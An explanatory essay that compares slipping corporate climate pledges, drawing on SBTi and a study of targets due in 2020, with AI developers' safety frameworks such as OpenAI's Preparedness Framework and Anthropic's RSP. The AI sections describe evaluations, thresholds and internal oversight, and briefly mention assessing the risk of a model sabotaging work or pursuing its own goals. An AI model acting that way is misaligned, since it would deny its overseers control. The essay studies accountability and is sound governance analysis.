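# Why corporate pledges with distant deadlines slip, and what that predicts for AI safety frameworks

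## Dated corporate pledges and AI safety frameworks

A corporate pledge is a public promise that a company makes about its own future conduct. Many are *dated pledges*, in which the company promises a stated result by a stated calendar date. For example, a supermarket chain promises to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, or a manufacturer promises to halve its emissions by 2030. Climate targets are the best documented kind. In *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) counted 1,245 of the world's roughly 2,000 largest listed companies with a net zero emissions target, up from 417 in December 2020.

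Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published *AI safety frameworks*, policies on how they will test their most capable models for catastrophic risk and limit that risk. Most of the promises in these frameworks fall due when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, not on a set date.

Many dated pledges slip, meaning the company does not deliver them as first stated, and many studies have now examined how often this happens and why. The question here is whether the same causes affect AI safety frameworks, and whether developers have amended and followed those frameworks, up to December 2026, as those causes would lead us to expect.

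### The parts of a climate target

De Lijn's *Science Based Targets* gives the full wording of a fairly typical target. De Lijn, which runs the buses and trams in Flanders, Belgium, promises to cut its scope 1 emissions by 46.2% from their 2019 level by 2030, and to buy only renewable electricity every year until then. It promises the same cut over the same period in its scope 3 emissions from purchased goods and services, fuel and energy-related activities, and staff travel.

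The scopes come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual accounting standard for corporate emissions. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which validates companies' climate targets against criteria it sets, builds its methods on that standard. *Scope 1* covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as De Lijn's diesel buses. *Scope 2* covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam the company buys, such as the electricity for De Lijn's trams. *Scope 3* covers all other indirect emissions along the value chain, from suppliers to the use of the company's products. A company does not control its scope 3 emissions directly, and they can be most of its total. A food manufacturer's emissions, for example, arise largely on farms it does not own.

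Each element of the target affects how hard it is to meet. A company whose baseline year had unusually high emissions has less left to do. The size of the cut comes from multiplying eleven years by 4.2 percentage points a year, the minimum pace in SBTi's standard method for limiting warming to 1.5°C. The scope 1 cut is absolute, meaning that it applies to total tonnes, so De Lijn must reach it even if it runs more buses. An intensity target would apply to emissions per passenger or per kilometre, and the company could meet it while its total emissions rose. The scope 3 target covers only the listed categories, and De Lijn's list omits the manufacture of vehicles and other long-lived equipment, which is a separate category in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

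CDP, which runs a global environmental disclosure system, asks companies to report the scopes and categories, base year, target year, target value and target type of each SBTi-approved target. If any one of these were missing, an outsider could not work out whether the company had done what it promised.

A company writes its own target. SBTi checks the target's design against its criteria, and an accounting firm may check the emissions figures the company later reports. At Nestlé, the Swiss food company, SBTi validated the targets and EY assured the 2023 performance figures, according to WBCSD's *Nestlé reduces its greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 and delivers significant progress*. Neither type of check can force a company to meet its target or prevent it from changing the target. BP, Shell and Equinor have all weakened near-term targets for emissions or clean energy. Straub and colleagues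 call such companies outliers, citing a review by the consultancy PwC in which nearly 85% of firms had kept or strengthened their targets.

Companies do meet some dated pledges. The European Commission lists a Nestlé commitment to cut emissions from a 2018 baseline by 20% by 2025 and 50% by 2030, and to reach net zero by 2050. Stone reported in *Nestlé exceeds interim emissions target for 2025* that the company achieved a 24.52% cut. In the same period, Nestlé fell short on plastics and deforestation-free sourcing.

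### The parts of an AI safety framework

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of model ability that might cause such harm: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and improving AI systems.

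For each kind of dangerous ability, OpenAI sets two *capability thresholds*, High and Critical, at which it requires stronger protection. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. It reaches Critical when it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or when it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

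OpenAI runs evaluations to check whether a model may have crossed a threshold. Most are automated tests, and the company decides in advance what score would indicate a possible crossing. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order slower work by human experts or outside laboratories. OpenAI describes the final determination as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so the scores alone do not decide it.

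*Safeguards* are measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. OpenAI can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask for, give access only to people it trusts, and confine the model to a sealed computing environment. Alongside these safeguards, security controls protect the model from theft and tampering.

If safeguards are not ready, OpenAI's commitments depend on which threshold the model has reached. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, that halt could end once the company has written the standard down. A separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, and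 OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

The checking is mostly internal as well. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Amendments to the framework go through the same process. Outside evaluators may take part "when available and feasible". SBTi approves companies' climate targets against criteria the companies did not write, but OpenAI gave no outside body that role for its thresholds.

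AI safety frameworks are recent. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to 19 September 2023, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. They found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legally required.

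### Dates and triggers

De Lijn's promise is due at the end of 2030 whatever happens before then, while OpenAI's promise about Critical models is due only when a model becomes Critical, which might be next month or never. A promise whose due date depends on an event is a *triggered commitment*, which AI policy writers often call an "if-then" commitment. The same document can contain both dated and triggered commitments. For example, OpenAI also promises to review its framework at least once a year.

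Nobody disputes when a dated pledge has come due. With a triggered commitment, somebody has to establish that the event has occurred, and at present that is usually the company that made the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Under the RSP as it then stood, crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had separately promised one.

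A threshold that nobody expects a model to reach for years is a harder case, because it looks a lot like a distant deadline. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity began that way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places the first version of the framework "well before models approached" such abilities. In April 2025 the company still had no Critical model of any kind. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

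No model triggered the promise for 32 months, and then the step from the first High model to the first Critical one took about seven. During those 32 months the promise was much like a 2030 target in 2020. The company could keep it with little effort, since it did not yet apply to any existing model, and outsiders could not tell whether the company would honour it. To that extent, the evidence on distant deadlines should apply here too.

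The resemblance weakens as the trigger approaches. De Lijn has known how many years it has since it chose its target. OpenAI had no fixed date to plan around, and it announced its doubts about Astra the day after it reached them, based on tests from the previous few days. But a developer can gain some time by training or releasing its models more slowly. OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. De Lijn can extend its 2030 deadline only by publicly changing its pledge. A developer short of time can also act less conspicuously, by judging that the evidence falls just below the threshold or by redrawing the threshold before a model reaches it.

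### Forecasts, aspirations and legal duties

A count of broken corporate pledges will come out too high if it includes forecasts. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document further before any of its models reached Critical, which was a forecast and did not commit the company to anything. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it had said that Astra might be Critical. The forecast was poor, though understandable, and OpenAI did not break a promise by missing it.

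An aspiration is hard to tell from a pledge because it can also have a baseline, a size, a scope and a deadline. Google set out to halve its operational emissions and some of its supply-chain emissions by 2030, from a 2019 baseline. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* notes that Google called this goal "intentionally aspirational" and reports that the company's emissions have instead risen by more than 80% since 2019. The label means that Google did not commit to reaching the goal, but a reader who saw only the numbers would reasonably have taken them for a promise.

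A public authority can enforce a legal duty even if the company has never promised anything. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) responded to that law and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI with a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its existing approach. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of that approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Those extra practices are voluntary, and OpenAI's leadership can change them.

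## The ways a corporate pledge slips

A company that is not going to reach a target can miss the deadline openly, or it can act earlier by moving the date, lowering the target, measuring the result differently or adding a condition. If it made the pledge as part of a group, the group can dissolve. All of these count as slips, whether or not the company was wrong to make the change.

### Missed and postponed pledges

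In an *open miss*, the original pledge is still in force at the deadline, and those who made it acknowledge missing it. In 2010 the board of the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, resolved that its members would help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020, mainly by changing how they bought palm oil, soy, beef, paper and pulp. They missed the goal, and in September 2020 the Forum launched a smaller coalition of members to continue the work, reasoning that companies could not end deforestation by each cleaning up its own supply chain. Because the members had promised only to help towards a collective result, nobody could work out how far any one of them had fallen short.

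In a *postponement*, a company keeps the promised result but moves the deadline. Unilever, the consumer goods company, promised in 2017 that all its plastic packaging would be reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025. In April 2024 it moved the deadline to 2030 for rigid packaging, such as bottles, and to 2035 for flexible packaging, such as sachets. It said it wanted fewer and more realistic goals.

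A company can also replace an old target without mentioning it. In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that it would cut its carbon intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that when 2020 arrived, the target did not appear in the airline's financial statements. By then Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Both were more ambitious than the old target, which made its absence easy to overlook. A target whose final outcome the company never reports is a *disappeared target*. Such targets are common enough to distort any count of successes.

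### Smaller targets and different measures

BP kept its deadline but lowered its target. In 2020 it aimed to cut the emissions from the oil and gas it produces by 35–40% by 2030. In February 2023 it reduced that to 20–30%, arguing that the world needed secure and affordable energy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two years later it planned to increase oil and gas production up to 2030, and its chief executive said the company had moved too far and too fast.

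Companies often combine a smaller target with a later date. Coca-Cola had promised to use 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030, and to collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold. In December 2024 it lowered the first target to 35–40% and the second to 70–75% of its bottles and cans, both by 2035. It attributed the changes to lessons learned and the difficulty of the problem.

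Shell's March 2024 revision is harder to classify because it weakened existing targets but also added a new ambition. The company had promised to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. It weakened the 2030 target to 15–20% and withdrew the 2035 target, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. It also added an ambition to cut its customers' emissions from oil products by 15–20% by 2030. This ambition covers total emissions rather than emissions per unit of energy, but it excludes natural gas, a large part of Shell's business.

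A company can also keep its headline number but count differently, which is a *changed measure*. According to Google's *Operating sustainably*, the company's website still carried a target in July 2024 to halve its "combined Scope 1, 2 (market-based), and 3 absolute emissions" by 2030. A year later, according to ESG Dive, Google began describing its targets as "ambition-based". Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, explains that the company now tracks its progress mainly by an "ambition-based" footprint. This footprint leaves out some scope 3 emissions and subtracts some clean energy purchases that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol does not yet recognise. Google also publishes its unadjusted emissions, so readers can compare the two.

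Some changes in how a company measures its progress are routine. A company that buys or sells a large business has to recalculate its baseline so that earlier years remain comparable. Other changes make the company look worse. Microsoft used to buy certificates from existing renewable projects, which lowered its reported emissions without necessarily adding clean power to the grid. It paused its use of them in its 2025 financial year. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that the company's stated emissions from purchased electricity then rose by 945% in a year, while its electricity use rose by 24%.

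### New conditions and dissolved groups

A company adds a *new condition* when it makes an unconditional pledge depend on something else. Google's pledge to reach net zero by 2030 is a disputed case. Google's *Environmental Report 2021* listed it among "a new set of ambitious commitments". In June 2026 Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, wrote that success "would require significant innovation in technology and policy". On that reading, Google breaks no promise if the innovation doesn't happen. She attributed the slow progress to Google building AI infrastructure faster than electricity grids are getting cleaner.

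Brandt also wrote that Google had been clear from the start that its goals were aspirational. The 2021 wording partly supports her, because under the word "commitments" the company wrote only that it would "aim" to achieve them. But ESG Dive noted that the label "moonshots" was a change from how Google had framed its targets before 2025. Someone who read the 2021 report would have had little reason to expect the later interpretation.

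The *end of the group* is a kind of slip that affects only collective pledges. The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021. Its members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets for 2030. The largest American banks left around the turn of 2025, and in April 2025 the remaining members loosened the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming. That October they voted to stop operating as a membership organisation and to keep the alliance's guidance available to any bank. They presented this as a better way to support banks.

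Banks could keep their own targets when the alliance closed, and some did, but their shared obligation ended. Before October 2025, a bank that dropped its 2030 target would have breached its membership terms. Afterwards, it was accountable only to its own shareholders and customers.

The changes came at very different distances from the deadline:

| Pledge | Change | First deadline | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
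| Consumer Goods Forum, deforestation | September 2020, new coalition | 2020 | About 3 months |
| Unilever, recyclable packaging | April 2024, postponed | 2025 | About 20 months |
| Google, net zero | June 2025, relabelled | 2030 | About 5½ years |
| Banking alliance, interim targets | October 2025, group closed | 2030 | About 5 years |
| Coca-Cola, recycled material | December 2024, reduced and postponed | 2030 | About 6 years |
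| BP, emissions from production | February 2023, reduced | 2030 | Almost 8 years |
| Shell, carbon intensity | March 2024, withdrawn | 2035 | Almost 12 years |

These are prominent cases, so they cannot show how often pledges slip. But they illustrate why waiting for the deadline is a poor way to check whether a company kept its pledge. By 2030, BP and Coca-Cola will have been working to easier targets for years, and an observer who looks only at the targets then in force may record a success even if the companies missed their original ones.

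### The 2030 climate goals of Microsoft, Google and Meta

Three of the companies that publish AI safety frameworks also have climate goals due in 2030. All three set those goals around 2020, before the boom in generative AI, and have since built data centres faster than they had expected.

Microsoft promised in 2020 to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits, and it still states that goal. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) put its emissions 23.4% above their 2020 level and called the task "a marathon, not a sprint". Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) disclosed a further rise of 25%. Together the two increases put emissions roughly 50% above their 2020 level, although part of the latest rise comes from the decision about certificates. The company wrote that it was willing to refine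 its strategies but was not lowering its ambition.

Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, told GeekWire in July 2026 that the company continued to focus on being carbon negative by 2030. When Axios asked whether it was on track, she declined to say so directly and instead spoke about the slow growth of clean technologies. The two answers are compatible because a company can keep a goal it no longer expects to reach.

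A second Microsoft pledge looks less secure. The company had set a target to match all its electricity use, hour by hour, with renewable energy purchases by 2030. *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the company was considering whether to delay or abandon this target, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions. They said Microsoft had made no final decision. A spokesperson said the company was still looking for ways to maintain its annual matching goal, but did not comment on the hourly one.

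Google's emissions are 81% above their 2019 level, according to ESG Dive, so the company would now need to cut them by about 72% in five years to meet its 2030 target. Google has not announced any change to the target, but it has moved its net zero pledge. In June 2025 the pledge had its own section on Google's sustainability website, and by July it was in an appendix of the annual report, according to a Canada's National Observer investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Google Deletes Net-Zero Pledge From Sustainability Website*.

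The wording has also loosened. In 2024 Google called net zero by 2030 a "goal" and set 2030 as the target year for halving its emissions. On its page *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, which it has updated since June 2026, Google calls net zero by 2030 an "ambition" and aims to halve its emissions "over time". The sentence about halving emissions no longer gives a date. A generous reader could still infer 2030, because Google describes the halving as a step towards net zero in that year, but if emissions are still high in 2031 the company will be able to point to the new wording.

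Meta has been the most direct about reconsidering its deadline. In 2020 it promised to reach net zero across its value chain by 2030. It also pledged to keep its scope 3 emissions in 2030 no higher than in 2021, and to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42%. On 19 November 2026 it announced that it was re-evaluating its timelines, including the 2030 date for net zero. Clancy (2026), in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, reports that Meta's net emissions rose by 45% in 2025 and that its scope 3 emissions were more than double their 2021 level. Two executives said the company had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs when it set the goals, but AI had since expanded faster than assumed and new clean power had faced long waits for permits and grid connections.

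Clancy notes that Meta is the first of the four big data centre companies to say publicly that it will reconsider its target dates. Meta has not yet said what it will change or when it will decide. Amazon, another of the four, has kept its climate pledge and added a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity.

### Telling a correction from a weakening

There are good reasons to let companies revise their pledges. A company may have misjudged what was technically possible when it set a target, and if its managers know they cannot reach it, keeping it on the website misleads investors. Critics who treat every revision as a betrayal also give companies a motive to revise quietly. Meta made headlines when it announced its review, whereas Google moved its pledge to an appendix, and journalists discovered the change by comparing versions of a website.

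A pledge is of little use unless it holds when keeping it becomes expensive. Companies gained goodwill in 2020 from promises about 2030. If a company's own growth excuses it from such a promise, the promise was little more than a forecast.

Both arguments can be right about the same revision, since a company can break a promise for a good reason. It therefore helps to record that the pledge has slipped, and then ask separately whether the change was a justified correction or a *weakening*, meaning one that narrows, loosens or removes a commitment without a good reason. Outsiders rarely know what managers were thinking, but they can examine the reasons managers gave, the direction of the company's other revisions, and what replaced the original pledge.

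A company's stated reason is more convincing if outsiders can check it, if it concerns something that changed after the pledge, and if the company did not cause the change. Meta's explanation does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third. Meta does not control how long a new solar farm waits for a grid connection, but it did decide how many data centres to build, and the wait would matter less if it had built fewer. BP's explanation in 2023 has a different weakness. The company did not cause the energy crisis, but it used a year-old shortage to justify a lower target for 2030.

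The direction of revisions is informative because honest errors should not all favour the company. BP relaxed its plans in 2023 and again in 2025. Microsoft's decision about certificates, by contrast, made its published record worse, which is some evidence that the company takes the measurement seriously, whether or not it meets the goal.

This test can mislead, though. A company that finds a target easy can overshoot it, as Nestlé did with its emissions cut for 2025, and has no need to announce a revision. The revisions that make the news will therefore tend to weaken targets, even if companies are honest. A shock to a whole industry, such as the demand for AI computing, will also push every company's targets in the same direction. The test is most useful over several rounds of targets at one company, where an observer can see whether it ever tightens a target that turned out to be easy.

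The replacement is usually the most revealing, because an outsider can compare it with the original line by line. An equally strong replacement would cover the same activities, demand at least as much, and be as easy to check. Coca-Cola's revision covers less. The company had aimed to sell a quarter of its drinks in refillable or returnable containers by 2030, and its new goals dropped that target without replacing it. Unilever's revision is more mixed. On the day it postponed its packaging target, it also replaced a promise to halve its use of virgin plastic by 2025 with a 30% cut by 2026. The new target is much smaller, but outsiders could soon check whether the company had met it.

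Two targets can also sound alike but differ greatly in difficulty. If Microsoft gave up hourly matching and kept annual matching, it could still advertise 100% renewable electricity. Under annual matching, a company can buy surplus solar power in summer to cover electricity from a gas plant on a winter night. Hourly matching, as Google defines it, requires clean power on the same grid in the same hour. Google has tried to do both, and in 2024 it matched 100% of its electricity use on an annual basis but only 66% hour by hour (12% in its Asia-Pacific region), according to its *2025 Environmental Report* (2025).

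Targets approved by the same outside body can also differ in how much they demand. The NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, compared two clothing companies whose targets SBTi has validated. H&M promises to cut its emissions by 56% by 2030 and to use renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Shein's 2030 target would allow its emissions to more than double from their 2021 level. Shein has promised renewable electricity only for its own operations, although 95% of its emissions come from its value chain.

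Meta's replacement pledge, when it comes, can be compared in the same way. If the company only moves net zero to a later year, outsiders will have nothing to check for a decade or more. A later date with a published emissions limit for each year until then would be a substantial commitment, and outsiders could start checking it in 2028, when Meta reports its 2027 figures.

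## How often climate targets are met, missed or dropped

To find out how often ordinary companies slip, a researcher has to take a large group of targets with the same deadline and look up what became of each one. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Jiang, Kim and Lu (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2025), did this for climate targets that ended in 2020, the first year in which many such targets fell due.

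### Targets that ended in 2020

The data came from CDP's annual questionnaire, in which companies list their active targets and report how much of each they have completed. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. They left out scope 3 emissions, which companies measure less consistently. This left 1,041 companies, which emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of scope 1 greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's emissions. On average, the companies had promised to cut emissions by about 24%.

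They classified each target by the company's last report on it. A target counted as achieved if the company reported 100% progress or called it achieved in 2020 or earlier. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, but had not reached it. It counted as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before that questionnaire without having reached it.

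Many companies had several targets. The failed group includes every company with at least one failed target. The achieved group includes companies with an achieved target and no failed one, even if another of their targets had disappeared. The disappeared group includes only companies whose targets had all disappeared.

Under these rules, 633 companies (60.8%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed and 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* swapped the first two figures, so anyone who knows the study from that article will think only 88 companies met their targets.

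The failure rate depends on what happened to the 320:

| Assumption about the disappeared targets | Failures | Companies counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies met all of them | 88 | 1,041 | 8.5% |
| Leave them out | 88 | 721 | 12% |
| Companies missed 63.2% of them | 290 | 1,041 | 28% |
| Companies missed all of them | 408 | 1,041 | 39% |

Jiang and colleagues could check some of the disappeared targets, because some companies that had promised an absolute cut still disclosed their emissions. They compared these companies' 2020 emissions with the abandoned targets and found that 63.2% had missed. They could not check intensity targets because they lacked the output or revenue figures that companies had used as denominators. The 28% in the table is a rough estimate that assumes those targets were missed at the same rate. It is still a better estimate than 12%, which would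 be right only if companies were no more likely to stop reporting on targets they were missing than on targets they were meeting.

The success rate in the energy sector depends heavily on whether targets that disappeared are counted. Of 28 companies, 15 met their targets, 2 failed and 11 had targets that disappeared. The success rate was 88% among the 17 companies with known outcomes and 54% among all 28.

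In total, 39% of the companies slipped, counting disappeared targets as slips even if the company reached them without reporting it. The true figure may be higher, since the study excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether.

Some targets disappeared for fairly innocent reasons. Finnair, for example, had already replaced its 2020 target with two more ambitious ones, though a tougher target for 2025 does not show whether it met the one for 2020. Jiang and colleagues think the companies whose targets disappeared are a mix of cases like this and others that dropped a target once they expected to miss it. On average, these companies had cut their emissions about as much as the successful ones, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the cases, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020 itself.

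Companies were also more likely to have targets disappear in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure (34%, against 22% elsewhere). Companies under more pressure may prefer to drop a target rather than be seen missing it, or the successes reported in less regulated countries may be less reliable. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The consequences of failing

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, but only 26 companies acknowledged the miss. Of those, 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed", while the other 10 left readers to compare the target with the result. Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. News media covered 48 successes, 3 failures and none of the targets that disappeared.

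The researchers then looked for penalties. They measured *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's price movement not explained by the market as a whole, over three days around each of three events: CDP's release of the data to investors on 11 October 2021, the publication of the company's own sustainability report, and any press coverage of the outcome. They found no significant reaction to failure in share prices or trading volumes.

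For the other penalties, they used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which compares the change from before to after the outcomes came out at companies that missed their targets with the change over the same period at companies that met theirs. They looked at the tone of media coverage on environmental issues, environmental scores from two rating providers (MSCI and Asset4), and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Again they found no significant penalty for missing a target.

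The researchers tested four innocent explanations for this result, and none accounted for it. Investors might have reacted earlier, when progress reports showed that a company was behind. The companies that failed might have set harder targets and earned some sympathy, or outsiders might have blamed the pandemic. In some industries, emissions may not matter much to investors. The one penalty the researchers found was that companies that missed unambitious targets had lower MSCI environmental scores than companies that met theirs.

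With only 88 failures, though, the tests could have failed to detect modest penalties. The test for shareholder proposals is the weakest because it covers only American companies, which accounted for just 16 of the failures.

The three companies whose failures made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Headlines mentioned the failures of FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% respectively, relative to the market, from the day before the article to ten days after it. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news could have moved two share prices over such a period, so this is only weak evidence that publicity hurts companies. All three had admitted the failure in their own reports, and journalists do not seem to have found any failures that companies had kept quiet about. Any harm from publicity therefore seems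 to have fallen on companies that disclosed their failures.

It may also deprive other companies of useful information. FedEx explained that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, and several industry articles then covered the problem. Lu told Trellis that other companies could learn from failures like these, but that most such failures "just go dark".

News media covered 89 companies' announcements of their 2020 climate targets, but only 51 companies' results. After companies announced targets, the long-term tone of their environmental news coverage and their scores from both rating providers improved significantly. Share prices did not move, so investors seem to have given companies no credit for the promise. A company could therefore get most of the reputational benefit when it announced a target, which is one reason to expect targets to slip.

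### How hard the targets were

A 61% success rate means less if companies promised cuts that would have happened anyway. For example, a company that buys electricity from a grid replacing coal with wind will see its scope 2 emissions fall even if it does nothing, so it can safely promise a cut of that size. Most of the 2020 targets also had no outside check on their ambition. SBTi had approved only 315 targets by June 2019, so it cannot have validated more than a minority of the 1,041 companies.

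Jiang and colleagues found that more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, which is some evidence against the idea that companies succeed mainly by aiming low. But companies choose their own targets, and one that already plans to close its coal boilers will promise more than one that does not. A 40% cut may be as safe for the first company as a 10% cut is for the second. A target's difficulty depends on how far it goes beyond what the company would have done without it, and a CDP questionnaire does not record that baseline.

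Companies with 2020 targets also had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies that reported to CDP. Companies that set their first targets later had performed worse environmentally before setting them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies had noticed that nobody enforced the targets, but it may equally be that the keenest companies act first. Either way, more of the companies with 2030 targets will struggle. Their targets are also steeper, at least where SBTi's standard method applies, because it requires cuts of 4.2 percentage points a year, or 42% over a decade. Companies will therefore probably meet a smaller share of their 2030 targets than of their 2020 targets.

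### SBTi's procedure

SBTi tries to screen out easy targets by checking how ambitious a target is before listing the company as having one. A company usually begins with what Norton Rose Fulbright's *Consultation on the Draft Standard* describes as a private "commitment letter", in which it pledges to set science-based targets within 24 months. SBTi then publicly lists the company as committed. A company that is ready can skip the letter and submit its targets directly.

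During the 24 months, the company measures its emissions, drafts its targets and submits them. SBTi's validation subsidiary checks the targets against the criteria and, if they pass, SBTi publishes their full wording, as it did for De Lijn. At least every five years, the company has to check its targets against the current criteria and update them if they fall short.

A company that has only sent the letter has committed to setting a target by a deadline, but it has not yet committed to any particular emissions cut. Some companies advertised the letter as if they already had a validated target. One company complained to SBTi that too many of its peers talked about science-based targets that had not been validated.

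Until 2023, a company that missed the 24-month deadline disappeared from SBTi's public list. *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* notes that the downloadable data contained no record of it either. A success rate calculated from that list would therefore have left out these companies, the same mistake as ignoring targets that disappeared.

SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022) ended this practice from 31 January 2023. SBTi would keep overdue companies on the list with the label "commitment removed" and no longer grant extensions case by case. Companies that were already overdue had until 31 July to submit. Any company could also withdraw before the policy began without being labelled, so the record of early broken commitments will always be incomplete.

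The first labels appeared in August 2023. edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* counted more than 100 labelled businesses, including Amazon.

### The commitments SBTi removed

Many more pledges came due the next year. Between June 2019 and October 2021, before the UN climate summit in Glasgow, SBTi and its partners had campaigned for companies to align their targets with 1.5°C, and 1,045 joined. Some promised only a near-term target, covering the next five to ten years. Others also promised a net zero target, for 2050 at the latest, and had until 31 January 2024 to submit it.

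SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) analysed 971 companies, 590 of which had promised to set a net zero target. Of those 590, 351 had set one or were having one validated. The other 239 (41%) had not, and SBTi marked their commitments as removed on 7 March 2024. Microsoft and Unilever were among them, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to scope 3 challenges*.

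These 239 companies had missed a deadline for submitting a target, not for cutting emissions. SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) adds that 60% of them, or about 143 companies, already had near-term targets in place. Those companies had submitted near-term targets that SBTi could check, but had not done the same for their long-term pledges. SBTi suggests that near-term targets fit companies' planning cycles, whereas few companies have any strategy that runs to 2050.

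Scope 3 became the standard explanation for the removals, including in edie's headline, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In SBTi's survey, 54% of respondents named scope 3 as a barrier to setting a net zero target. The survey happened to have 239 respondents, the same as the number of removals, but they were a different group, and 84% of them had some kind of target.

SBTi separately asked companies that had missed the deadline for their reasons, and 62 replied. About a third said the standard for net zero targets had not existed when they made the commitment. SBTi published it only in October 2021, as the campaign was ending. About a quarter were not certain they could achieve the target, and about a fifth cited scope 3 emissions, which probably also explain some of the doubts about achieving the target. BSR's *1.5°C Targets* lists the same three reasons as the most common.

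Other companies told SBTi that they had not known about the deadline until the final reminders, or that the employees responsible for the pledge had left. Of the 62 companies, 92% said they still intended to submit targets.

The label seems to have had some effect. SBTi reports that 9% of the companies in the campaign submitted their targets in the three months before the January 2024 deadline. It thinks the deadline may have motivated them, though it also sent more reminders in those months.

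SBTi's annual summary counts validated and committed companies but not removed ones, so the current number of removed companies has to be estimated. SBTi's *Target Dashboard* now holds 16,018 records. In August 2026 more than 11,600 companies had validated targets, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026). At the end of 2025 about 2,600 more had active commitments but no target. If that last figure has held steady, at most about 1,800 companies have lost a commitment and have no validated target. This estimate excludes companies like the 143 that lost one commitment but kept a near-term target.

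A company can also abandon a target that SBTi has validated. In July 2024 Air New Zealand dropped its 2030 target of cutting carbon intensity by 28.9% from the 2019 level and said it would withdraw from SBTi, though it kept its aim of net zero by 2050. It blamed late deliveries of more efficient aircraft and the cost and scarcity of sustainable aviation fuel, which FedEx had also found hard to get. Only two of the six airlines that took part in the campaign set targets.

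### How SBTi revised its own standard

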